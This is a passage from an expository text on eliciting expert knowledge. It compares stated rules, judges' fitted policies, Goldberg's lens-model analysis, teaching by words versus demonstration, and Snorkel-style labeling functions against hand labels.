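Mahoney and Mooney tested how much Jacobsen's rules helped a program that could also learn from cases. Their program, RAPTURE, started from the stated rules and adjusted the weights, adding conditions where necessary. With few training cases, it did much better than methods that learned from cases alone, and it kept a significant lead over most of them up to 80 cases. By 150 cases the lead was gone. A version of RAPTURE without Jacobsen's rules caught up even sooner and finished slightly ahead. Mahoney and Mooney's explanation is that the stated rules helped mainly with diseases that were easy to recognize, which a program can also learn easily, and did little for the few that are hard to tell apart. The rules therefore saved the program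 roughly a hundred diagnosed plants, which would be a lot for a rare disease but not for a common one.

### Comparing the weights people state with the weights they use

Psychologists had been inferring rules from verdicts since about 1960, using a method called *judgment analysis*. A judge (a clinician, say, or an admissions officer) rates a set of cases, each described by the same list of cues in numerical form. The researcher then fits a linear regression, which finds the weights b that bring a weighted sum of the cues x as close as possible to the judge's verdicts:

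predicted verdict = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_K x_K

Psychologists call the fitted weights the judge's *policy*. A researcher can test whether judges know their own policies by asking them to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, then comparing their answers with the fitted weights, rescaled to add up to 100. Suppose the nurse from the orthopedic clinic rates 200 messages for urgency and says that pain deserves 40 points, swelling 30 and time since surgery 30. The regression might give 70, 25 and 5. The nurse would then seem to pay far more attention to pain than the nurse believes, and hardly any to time since surgery.

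But the fitted weights can mislead too. If patients who report swelling almost always also report severe pain, the regression has very little evidence for dividing the weight between the two, and weights of 45 for pain and 50 for swelling might fit the verdicts nearly as well. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, writes that researchers had used such models, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine cues. The models' ability to *predict* clinicians' verdicts was much less controversial. A safer test of self-knowledge is therefore to predict verdicts on new cases with both the stated policy and the fitted one, and see which comes closer.

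Ben-David and Mandel did essentially that with business students and a subject the students knew well, the quality of lecturers. Each student graded about 95 imaginary lecturers, described by four scores, on a five-point scale. The students then wrote if-then rules meant to reproduce their grades. Grading took most of them less than 20 minutes and writing the rules took over an hour. Of the 39 who graded, only 14 finished their rules to their satisfaction. The researchers fitted several models to 70% of each student's grades and tested the models and the rules on the other 30%.

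| Source of the predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network fitted to the student's grades | 0.32 |
| Linear regression fitted to the student's grades | 0.53 |
| The student's own rules | 1.27 |

The neural network predicted the grades better than the rules did for all 14 students who thought they had succeeded, and the regression did so for 13 of them. The students' rules, an average of 13 each, did worse than giving every lecturer the average grade, which would have produced a mean squared error of about 0.98 because the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99.

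This comparison is cleaner than the soybean one because each student supplied both the rules and the verdicts, so it tested only whether the two matched. The students were not experts, though, and they could not revise their rules. A rule that covers many cases and is wrong about some of them can also greatly increase the squared error. With a chance to see where the rules failed and fix them, the students would surely have done better, as Jacobsen apparently did.

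People seem to be better at recognizing their own policy than at stating it. The psychologists Reilly and Doherty found that judges could often pick out the policy fitted to their own judgments from among other people's, even though they had not been able to describe it well. If that is right, stated rules perform poorly more because people have trouble describing their policies than because they completely lack self-knowledge. The finding also suggests that it would be better for the expert to decide cases first and then comment on a draft policy.

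Michie's laboratory worked in roughly this order. The expert supplied example decisions, and a program induced rules from them and displayed the rules on a screen. The expert then judged whether the rules made sense. If they didn't, the expert could edit them directly but more often added examples and ran the program again. In the soybean work, the expert, Jacobsen, adopted the induced rules. But an expert can find a rule sensible without using it to make decisions. Approval is stronger evidence that the expert uses the rules if the researcher also shows the expert a few plausible rules inferred from someone else's decisions and the expert rejects them.

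### The lens model equation

So far the standard has been agreement with the expert. If somebody also knows the truth about each case, such as the patient's actual diagnosis, researchers can ask whether a model of the expert is more accurate than the expert. The *lens model* answers this by treating the cues as a lens through which the judge sees the truth. It fits one regression that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. The judge's accuracy is then

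r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

Every letter stands for a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

- r_a is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the world is (the *e* stands for environment).
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the weighted sum fitted to them. It measures how predictable the judge is (the *s* stands for subject).
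- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge weights the cues much as they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge picks up something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a symptom that matters only in combination with another.

The equation comes from splitting the verdicts and the truth each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. If each total is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its two parts have standard deviations of R and √(1 − R²). The correlation between the two weighted sums is G, and the correlation between the two remainders is C. Regression leaves each remainder uncorrelated with the cues, so the equation has no other terms.

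Now replace the judge with the weighted sum fitted to the judge's verdicts. The sum follows its own weights perfectly, so R_s becomes 1, the second term vanishes, and the model's accuracy is simply G · R_e. Its advantage over the judge is

G · R_e · (1 − R_s) − C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

The first part is what the model gains by applying the judge's weights every time, and the second is what it loses by leaving out any valid judgment that doesn't fit a weighted sum. Which part is larger depends on the task and the judge, so researchers had to measure it.

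### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had been clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic and had a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile from least to most psychotic without knowing the diagnosis. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered and that adding them up would work badly. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores should have been a poor substitute for a psychologist's rating.

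For the typical psychologist in the study, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The equation gives

r_a = 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

Goldberg measured an average of 0.28, and the small difference arises because these inputs are rounded averages over 29 people. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Consistency added about 0.07, and leaving out whatever the psychologists saw in the patterns subtracted about 0.05. So the clinicians were right that patterns carried some information, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from the patterns.

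Goldberg fitted a separate model to each psychologist, using only that person's ratings and not the actual diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. The result held in a fairer test, in which Goldberg built the models on some of the profiles and compared model and psychologist on the rest. The model was more accurate 86% of the time when he used half the profiles for fitting, and 72% of the time when he used a tenth of them (86 profiles).

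However, an average rise from 0.28 to 0.31 would be hard to notice in a clinic, and in one of the seven groups of patients the typical psychologist beat the model by 0.07. Neither the psychologists nor the models did well. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Goldberg concluded that where outcomes are known, people should fit a model to them and use experts to look for new cues. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) cites Meehl's 1954 review of studies that pointed the same way. Goldberg reserved modeling the expert for places without reliable outcomes, such as a suicide prevention center, where the staff only occasionally learn what happened to a caller.

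### Why a copy can be more accurate than the expert

Goldberg's explanation is that boredom, tiredness and distraction lead clinicians to judge the same profile differently on different occasions, and this random error can only reduce their accuracy. A regression over hundreds of verdicts largely averages out these errors and keeps the weights the clinician usually applies. Goldberg quotes two psychologists, Dudycha and Naylor, who thought that once researchers had the human's strategy, the human should be "removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy".

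The group results support this explanation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists should also cancel random error, and the averaged rating was more accurate (0.35) than the typical psychologist or the typical model. If modeling helps by removing noise, modeling the average should add little. A model of the averaged rating scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Most of the noise was already gone, so the model mainly lost what the psychologists had seen in the patterns. Pooling several experts may therefore be better than modeling one, but every expert then has to judge every case, while a model can rate new cases without them.

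Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge shapes by size, form and color. The experimenters made the correct answers depend on combinations of these cues. By the end of training, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the correct ones, while a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers correlated 0.89 with the correct ones. A simple model can evidently outperform the person it was fitted to even when the true rule is not simple.

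These results complicate the use of held-out agreement as a measure of success, because when a model and the expert disagree on an unseen case, either may be wrong. Goldberg reports that for many clinical tasks a weighted sum predicts a judge's verdicts about as well as the judge's repeated verdicts agree. Where that holds, the model has reached the limit set by the judge's consistency, and further gains in agreement would mean reproducing the judge's random errors. To find this limit, a researcher has to repeat some cases unannounced and measure how often the expert's verdict changes.

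In Goldberg's data, the psychologists whose ratings were most predictable were no more accurate than the others, so consistency is also no guide to which expert to copy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed were either much better or much worse. Choosing someone who agreed with the group therefore avoided the worst models but did not reliably find the best.

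### What a fitted model leaves out

A model of an expert's judgments removes the random errors but keeps the systematic ones. If every psychologist in a hospital gives too much weight to the same score, a model of any one of them, or of their average judgment, will too. Cronbach and Gleser gave this warning in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes.

A model also can't use a cue that isn't in the data. This didn't put the models at a disadvantage in Goldberg's study because the psychologists saw only the same 11 scores. On a ward, they would have met the patient, heard how the patient spoke and perhaps talked to the family. The study shows that a weighted sum combines 11 numbers slightly better than a typical psychologist does, but the psychologists had no chance to use anything else they knew. The soybean test was similarly limited, since a pathologist in the field could have noticed things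 that were not among the features.

Rare cues are a problem even when the data include them. If a cue appears in only one of 200 profiles, the best-fitting weight is whatever exactly reproduces the psychologist's verdict on that profile, including any mistake. The weight would start to be informative with 20 such profiles, but at the same rate that would take 4,000 profiles in total. The problem would barely show in overall accuracy, as with rare emergencies in triage.

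A stated rule is far more efficient for cues like these. A psychologist can say "if a relative filled in the questionnaire, ignore the scores", and no examples are needed. But the same psychologist would probably struggle to say how much each of the 11 scores should count when the patient did fill it in, and a few hundred rated profiles convey those weights better.

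## A teaching game that compares language with demonstration

Nobody knew the true rules for telling soybean diseases apart, so researchers could score the stated and induced rules only by how many plants they classified correctly. In a laboratory game, researchers can invent the rule, give it to one person to teach, and check exactly what another person has learned. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) used such a game to compare teaching in words with teaching by demonstration.

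Two strangers play online, one as the teacher and one as the learner. The screen shows a cluster of five objects in each corner. Every object is blue or pink, a square or a triangle, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. Four kinds are worth one point each, and the other four are worth minus one. Only the teacher can see these values, and only the learner can collect objects.

In each of ten rounds, the learner has 30 seconds to study the screen and 8 seconds to move around it collecting objects. Both players then see the net score, and the teacher gets a turn. In some pairs, the teacher types messages, which the learner can't answer. In others, the teacher plays the same level while the learner watches. At the end, the learner says what each of the eight kinds of object is worth, and the number of correct answers is the main measure of success.

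### Simple and complex rules

The first experiment used rules at three levels of *Boolean complexity*, which is roughly the number of times the shortest statement of a rule mentions a feature. Of the pairs who started, 208 finished all ten rounds. The last column of this table compares the odds of a correct answer after messages with the odds after demonstrations, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

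| Complexity | Example of a rule | Odds after messages ÷ odds after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triangles are good | 1.2 |
| 4 | Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good | 2.3 |
| 6 | Solid triangles and hollow blue shapes are good | 3.6 |

The ratios follow from a regression by Sumers and colleagues, with coefficients of 0.38 for language, −0.29 for each unit of complexity and 0.11 for their interaction (all p < 0.001). In the regression, language is +1, demonstration is −1, and complexity is the difference from the average of the three levels, 3.67. The ratio for a rule of complexity c is therefore e raised to the power 2 × (0.38 + 0.11 × (c − 3.67)). For example, multiplying the odds by 3.6 would raise a 60% chance of a correct answer to 84%.

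So language made little difference when one feature determined the answer, but a large one when features had to be combined. The exact ratios are less reliable than the trend because the regression assumes that the gap widens steadily from 1 to 4 to 6. The value of 6 comes from a catalogue by the psychologist Jacob Feldman, yet the example in the table uses only four mentions. The third rule is harder than the second mainly because it involves all three features.

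Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to end up with a simpler rule than the true one. For the same true rule, their answers implied a rule about half a unit less complex than the one implied by message readers' answers. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045). Some teachers may have simplified on purpose, since a roughly correct rule still earns points.

### Inferring a rule from examples

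A demonstration leaves the learner to work out which rule the teacher is following. Suppose the teacher picks up two solid triangles. Perhaps all triangles are good, or perhaps only solid ones are. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each rule after the examples:

P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the rival rules

P(rule) is the *prior*, how plausible the rule seemed beforehand. P(examples | rule) is the *likelihood*, how probable these examples would be if the rule were true. If each example is a random draw from the good kinds, a rule that covers k kinds gives any one of them a probability of 1/k. "Triangles" covers 4 of the 8 kinds, so the likelihood of the two examples is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. "Solid triangles" covers 2, so the likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With equal priors, the narrower rule gets

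(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.8

The reason is that if hollow triangles were good too, drawing a solid one twice would be something of a coincidence. This preference for narrow rules, which Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* calls the *size principle*, strengthens with every example. In his experiment, eight people saw the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 and judged which other numbers belonged with them. They overwhelmingly accepted powers of two and rejected the rest, although "even numbers" fits all four examples. But people don't always reason this way. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they followed the principle more often when told that the examples came from within the category, but still not consistently.

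People also prefer simple rules. In the model of Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, the prior probability of a rule falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols needed to write it. "Solid triangles" mentions one more feature than "triangles". If that makes it a quarter as plausible beforehand, the two examples leave the learner undecided:

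| Solid triangles shown | P("solid triangles"), equal priors | P("solid triangles"), if "triangles" starts 4 times as plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In the experiment, the true rule always covered four kinds, so the size principle could not help a learner choose it over a simpler rule that also covered four. For example, if the true rule is "solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" and the teacher starts by collecting solid pink ones, "pink" fits equally well and mentions three fewer features. Each extra feature divides a rule's initial plausibility by 4, so "pink" starts out 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as plausible as the true rule.

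Then the teacher picks up a hollow blue square. A learner who trusted every example would rule out "pink", but Goodman and colleagues allow for a few examples to be mistakes. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) applies their model to eight objects with three two-valued features. Under one of its two noise settings, a contrary example makes a rule about 16 times less plausible relative to a rule that fits. "Pink" would still be ahead by 4 to 1 after one hollow blue shape, and would fall behind by the same margin after a second. This could explain why people who watch demonstrations settle on simple rules. Developers face a similar ambiguity when they train a language model on replies that fit several different values.

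The learner can also draw inferences from the objects a teacher leaves behind in a demonstration. If the teacher passes right by a hollow triangle, the triangle is probably bad. But the teacher has only 8 seconds, so when an object is farther away, the learner can't tell whether the teacher avoided it or skipped it because it was out of the way.

### Teachers who can't see the features

The second experiment tested whether language works well because teachers can name features. It used only the two lowest levels of complexity, and 284 pairs finished. Some teachers had the same view as before, while others saw which objects were good or bad but not their shape, color or fill.

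Hiding the features badly hurt teaching by message but had little effect on teaching by demonstration (interaction coefficient 0.34, p < 0.001). If the coding was the same as in the first experiment, hiding the features cut the odds of a correct answer after a message to about a quarter of what they would have been if teaching by message had suffered no more than teaching by demonstration. It also lowered learners' total scores over ten rounds by about 16.5 points more for messages than for demonstrations. Even when the rule was as simple as "triangles are good", pairs whose teachers wrote messages without seeing the features scored lower than the demonstration pairs.

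Teachers who could see the features wrote about shapes and colors, while those who couldn't wrote things like "top left the top 2 are negative". One teacher in the second group gave the value of every object in every round, which in principle tells the learner more than a demonstration does. But most of that group wrote more than the teachers who could see the features and still conveyed less. The result held when Sumers and colleagues removed the pairs whose teachers had misunderstood the task, and again in a follow-up with a layout that made it easier to refer to particular objects.

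"Top left the top 2 are negative" is a pair of *labels*, even though it is written in English, while "Filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" is a *heuristic*. The experiment therefore compares three of the four forms of expression. Its findings about language mostly show that heuristics work better than labels when a teacher has only ten short turns. It provides little evidence about large sets of labels.

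The demonstrators hardly needed to see the features to play well. Three quarters of their 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score on the level, and that share didn't differ significantly between conditions. At the middle level of complexity, they rated the game easy while their learners rated it hard, whether or not the teacher could see the features. Their learners did poorly with these rules in both conditions, so demonstration was robust to hiding the features but not very effective.

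An earlier version of the game had found the same interaction. In the study by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Shape determined whether an object was good, bad or worthless, and color determined by how much. These are the average final scores of the 164 pairs:

| | Teacher sees values, shapes and colors | Teacher sees only values |
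|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Learners who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't raise scores on average. Players who could see the values themselves averaged 168.

When teachers shared the learner's view, learners taught by language and by demonstration scored almost equally but learned different things. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths estimated how much each learner valued each feature from the objects the learner chose. Learners who had watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles of any color, which were all worth something. Only those who had read messages about features gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. But many of their teachers, like the surgeons, stated less than they could have. They mentioned the best objects immediately, and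 mentioned other useful facts, such as that triangles were worthless, only later or never.

### Showing a task and merely doing it

The demonstrators in these games mostly played for points, but people can also demonstrate in order to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, had 58 people move across a grid to a goal. All of them knew which tile colors were safe and which would lose them points. Half were just asked to do the task, while the other half knew that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid.

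Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were showing it wandered over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth. Those showing the task revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others, but won about as many points. When Ho and colleagues fed both sets of routes to a standard algorithm that infers goals from behavior, it recovered the true values better from the routes of people who were showing the task.

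Human observers benefit too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed such routes to new people and asked which colors were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for routes made to teach. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a further factor of 1.14.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, explain such behavior with a model in which the teacher anticipates the learner's inference:

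P(teacher picks the examples) ∝ P(learner infers the rule from them)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favors the most helpful examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the rule. The learner applies Bayes' rule, assuming the teacher chooses this way. Shafto and colleagues tested the model by asking people to teach the position of a rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. Teachers put points in opposite corners or just beyond the edge, where they rule out the most alternatives. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

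The same reasoning applies to the two solid triangles. A helpful teacher whose rule was "triangles" would have picked one solid triangle and one hollow one. If the learner knows this, two solid triangles are much stronger evidence for "solid triangles" than the figure of 0.8 suggests.

One likely reason most of the demonstrators in the Sumers games just played well is that any detour in an 8-second level left time for fewer objects, whereas detours over safe tiles in Ho's grid carried no penalty. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers in the 2020 game knew their own scores wouldn't count. Choosing helpful examples may also be hard when the rule combines features. Searcy and Shafto argue in *Learning biases for teaching boolean concepts* that teaching such rules by example is impossible unless the teacher knows which rules the learner tends to favor.

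Both Sumers games may therefore underestimate demonstrations by a teacher who has time to plan them. The difference between showing and doing matters for elicitation because many records of expert work are records of doing. For example, the replies that Gatto and colleagues used to recover triage labels came from clinicians who were answering patients and had no reason to make clear what had settled each case. Asking the nurse to choose and answer ten messages *for a trainee* would probably produce more informative examples than taking ten replies from the clinic's files.

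### Agents that invent their own language

People who play these games already share a language, which might by itself explain the advantage of messages. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed the shared language by training pairs of small neural networks from scratch. The teacher network receives the value of every color and shape, and the student network has to pick the best of three objects. The teacher can send the student either a message of ten symbols, from a vocabulary of 80 that mean nothing at first, or two examples of the choices it would make.

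With three colors and three shapes, demonstration did better on combinations of values that were absent from the networks' training. As the number of colors and shapes rose to six each, the language pairs still did fairly well, but the demonstration pairs got worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalizations such as "red is good".

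They predict from this that demonstration may also be better for people when the task is very simple, but that seems doubtful for people who share a language. There are only 36 ways to assign the values to three colors and three shapes, and the networks trained on 80% of them. The language pairs did as well as the demonstration pairs on those and fell behind only on new ones, so their invented code had probably overfitted to the few assignments they trained on. English speakers don't have to invent a code, and in Experiment 1 of the 2023 study, where the players could use English, the fitted odds slightly favored messages even for the simplest rule.

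The networks' results for teachers with limited experience are more surprising. When a teacher had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments, students who saw its demonstrations did no better than chance, but students who received its messages did well above it. In the run that Yu and colleagues examined, the teacher used only two messages. Each could only have conveyed a coarse generalization, such as which colors tend to be good, but unlike the demonstrations, these generalizations carried over to new cases.

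### Knowing which without knowing why

Sumers and colleagues did not study experts, so applying their results to experts is an interpretation. A teacher who can see which objects are good but not their features resembles an expert who recognizes a case but can't say why. Both can give verdicts and act correctly, but neither can state the rule. If the comparison holds, asking such an expert for heuristics will work badly, while demonstrations will lose little of their effectiveness. Teaching practice partly fits this. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking and medical procedures rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large specialized vocabularies.

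The teachers who saw only values differ from real experts in at least two ways. The features were missing from their screens, so no interviewer could have drawn them out. An expert does perceive the features, at least in Polanyi's account, and the right question sometimes brings them to mind, as it did for the cricothyrotomy surgeons. Real experts should therefore state rules better than these teachers did.

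The other difference is that learners in the game could see all three features and had nothing else to consider, which makes demonstration look better than it might be in practice. A trainee who watches the nurse answer the message about the sore calf sees dozens of details and may miss the one that mattered, or may not yet be able to perceive it. In the game, demonstrations already worked poorly when the rule combined just two features, so an expert whose judgment depends on combinations they can't name will need far more than ten demonstrations.

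Many experts can name some features but not others. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggest that when a teacher and learner see different things, the teacher should first convey the general behavior with demonstrations and then correct specific mistakes in words. Neither of their games tested this, because each teacher could use only one medium.

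## Labeling functions against hand labels: the Snorkel studies

The teachers in the collecting game had only ten short turns, which favored rules over labels. An expert who helps build a real classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) may have hours or days to write rules or label cases. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found in 2000 that labeling was the better use of that time, but researchers at Stanford found in 2017 that writing rules was better. Differences in how the software uses the rules explain much of the disagreement.

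### How data programming works

Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, proposed the Stanford method, which has three stages:

1. The expert writes *labeling functions*, which are heuristics in the form of short programs. Each function looks at a case and votes +1 for one label, −1 for the other, or 0 to abstain.
2. A *label model* estimates how accurate each function is from the pattern of agreements and conflicts, without seeing any correct labels. It then combines the votes on each case into a probability.
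3. A classifier trains on the cases and their probabilities.

The functions can be wrong and can contradict each other. The general name for training on cheap, imperfect labels like these is *weak supervision*.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented software that carries out all three stages. One test task was to find statements in medical papers that a chemical causes a disease. A typical function looks for the word "causes" between the names of the chemical and the disease. It votes true if the chemical comes first and false if the disease does, and it abstains if the word isn't there.

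The nurse at the orthopedic clinic could write functions for urgent messages in the same way:

- *Symptoms* votes +1 for a danger sign, such as a sore calf after leg surgery, and −1 for a harmless complaint, such as an itchy scar.
- *Request* votes +1 if the patient asks to be seen and −1 if the patient asks about exercise.
- *Tone* votes +1 for words like "worried" and −1 for words like "just wondering".

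Suppose the patient with the sore calf writes that they are just wondering whether to carry on with the stairs. The symptoms function votes +1, but the request and tone functions vote −1, so a simple majority vote would leave the patient waiting.

### Weighting the votes

A label model avoids this by giving more weight to more accurate functions. Let a_j be the chance that function j is right when it votes. Assume this chance is the same for urgent and non-urgent messages, and that the functions make mistakes independently of each other.

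When function j votes, its vote is correct with probability a_j. A vote of +1 therefore has probability a_j if the message is urgent and 1 − a_j if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds that the message is urgent by a_j / (1 − a_j). A vote of −1 divides the odds by the same amount. An abstention doesn't change the odds because, under the model's assumptions, a function abstains equally often on urgent and non-urgent messages.

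If the two labels are equally common, the odds start at 1. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into a weighted vote S, where v_j is the vote of function j:

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_m v_m, with w_j = ln(a_j / (1 − a_j))

The probability of + is 1 / (1 + e^−S), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. For the message about the calf:

| Function | Accuracy | Weight | Vote | Contribution |
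|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 0.9 | 2.20 | +1 | +2.20 |
| Request | 0.7 | 0.85 | −1 | −0.85 |
| Tone | 0.6 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.41 |

The total is 0.94, which gives a probability of 0.72 that the message is urgent. The symptoms function outweighs the other two together. A function that was right only half the time would get a weight of zero.

The figure of 0.72 holds only if half of all messages are urgent. If only 10% are, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the same three votes give a probability of 0.22. For rare labels, a label model therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how rare they are.

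### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

The label model has to work out the accuracies for itself. When there are two possible labels, two functions agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three functions give three such equations with three unknowns. If the nurse's functions have the accuracies in the table, symptoms and request agree on 66% of the messages they both vote on, symptoms and tone on 58%, and request and tone on 54%. The left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.9. The same steps give 0.7 for request and 0.6 for tone.

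We must also assume that the functions are better than chance, because three functions that were wrong as often as these are right would agree with each other just as often. Ratner and colleagues use a more general method, which searches for the accuracies that make the full set of observed votes most probable.

The method can fail badly when functions make the same mistakes. In an example from Ratner and colleagues, five functions always vote alike and are right half the time, while five others vote independently and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the first five are perfect and the other five are no better than chance. Snorkel therefore searches the votes for correlated pairs of functions and avoids counting them as separate evidence.

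That helps with functions that are variants of each other, but a deeper problem remains when one expert writes them all. If the nurse wrongly believes that dangerous clots always cause severe pain, and several functions reflect that belief, they will seem accurate because they agree. Somebody has to check the functions against correct labels to find the error.

### Cases that no function reaches

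The label model only combines votes, so it has no evidence about a message when every function abstains. The classifier can still classify that message because it learns from the full text, including other words that tend to appear in messages the functions label urgent. During training, a message with a 0.72 probability of being urgent counts as 0.72 of an urgent message and 0.28 of a non-urgent one.

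One medical paper, for example, contained the phrase "weakness after magnesium administration", about a patient with a muscle disease. All 33 functions abstained on whether magnesium had caused the disease, but the trained classifier correctly answered yes. Ratner and colleagues report these F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for four tasks that involve finding facts in text:

| Task | Label model | Classifier | Classifier trained on hand labels |
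|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 33.8 | 54.1 | not measured |
| Pain in patient records | 74.9 | 81.4 | not measured |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

The classifier did better than the functions in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth. In the disease task, recall rose from 30% with the functions to 54% with the classifier, while precision fell from 52% to 39%, so the classifier found many more true statements but also produced more false positives.

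In the 2016 paper, Ratner and colleagues also prove a result in favor of rules. Under certain conditions, the expert can write a fixed number of functions and the classifier will keep improving as it is trained on more *unlabeled* cases, at the same rate as if somebody had labeled them all.

One condition is that the votes contain all the information in the case about its correct label. For an expert with tacit judgment, this condition fails almost by definition, because the votes leave out anything the nurse notices but can't put into a function. More unlabeled messages will help the classifier generalize from the nurse's stated rules, but they can't supply a consideration that none of the rules reflects.

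### The Snorkel workshop

Ratner and colleagues invited 15 biomedical researchers to a workshop to test whether writing labeling functions saves time. All of them could program in Python, and 80% rated their skill as intermediate or better. On the first day, they had about 4.5 hours of instruction and 2.5 hours to write functions. The task was to decide whether two people named in a news article were married to each other.

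One participant declined to write labeling functions. The other 14 wrote a median of 10, typically two lines long. Most functions checked for particular words, like the keyword rules that social media users write to hide comments.

For comparison, Ratner and colleagues estimated what a person could achieve by labeling pairs of names for the whole seven hours. At 10 seconds per label, that comes to about 2,500 labels. They drew 15 random samples of this size from a larger labeled set and trained a classifier on each.

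| F1 score | 14 participants' functions | 15 samples of 2,500 hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Highest | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Lowest | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The mean score was 45% higher with labeling functions than with hand labels, and eight participants matched or beat the hand-labeled models. Scores varied widely, though, and the weakest participants would have done better labeling by hand. They tended to write too few functions that voted *no*. Over 90% of the pairs were unmarried, but reasons for calling two people unmarried don't come to mind easily. The best participants had one or two functions that voted no on a large share of the pairs, and several fairly accurate ones that voted yes.

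The hand labels came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and not from the participants. Three workers judged each pair and the majority decided, so 2,500 labels took about three times the work counted in the comparison, which in this respect favored hand labeling.

The study favored functions in other respects. The hand-labeled pairs were a random sample, so only about 200 of the 2,500 were married couples, and a labeler who could search for promising pairs would have found more. The participants also had a small set of correct labels to check their functions against, and the comparison leaves out the work of producing those labels. The paper's claim that experts built models 2.8 times faster appears to come from dividing 7 hours by 2.5, which leaves out the time spent on instruction.

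The study's main limitation as evidence about elicitation is that the task needed no expertise. Any fluent reader can tell whether an article describes two people as married, so Ratner and colleagues could use crowd workers' labels as the standard. The participants were biomedical experts with no special knowledge of marriages in the news. The study shows that educated people with some programming skill can quickly put common knowledge into rules, but not that a radiologist could do the same for spotting tumors.

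Encouragingly, the workshop showed that a label model can get nearly as much from a group of beginners as from practiced function writers. When Ratner and colleagues pooled all 125 functions and allowed for correlations, the label model scored 56.6. It scored 50.0 with the best participant's functions alone and 57.4 with 11 functions written by Snorkel's developers.

### The same people doing both

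A test of a later system, Fonduer, compared the two methods more directly. Fonduer extracts facts from documents with tables and complicated layouts, and the task was to search manufacturers' data sheets for the maximum voltage that a transistor can withstand. Ten people who knew some Python but had no expertise in electronics spent 30 minutes labeling by hand and 30 minutes writing functions. Half started with labeling.

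On average, participants labeled 285 candidates by hand, while their labeling functions, about seven per person, labeled 19,075. The average F1 was 0.26 for hand labels and 0.49 for functions, after the developers removed two of the ten participants as outliers. While labeling by hand, participants often said they wished they could apply a pattern to every candidate at once.

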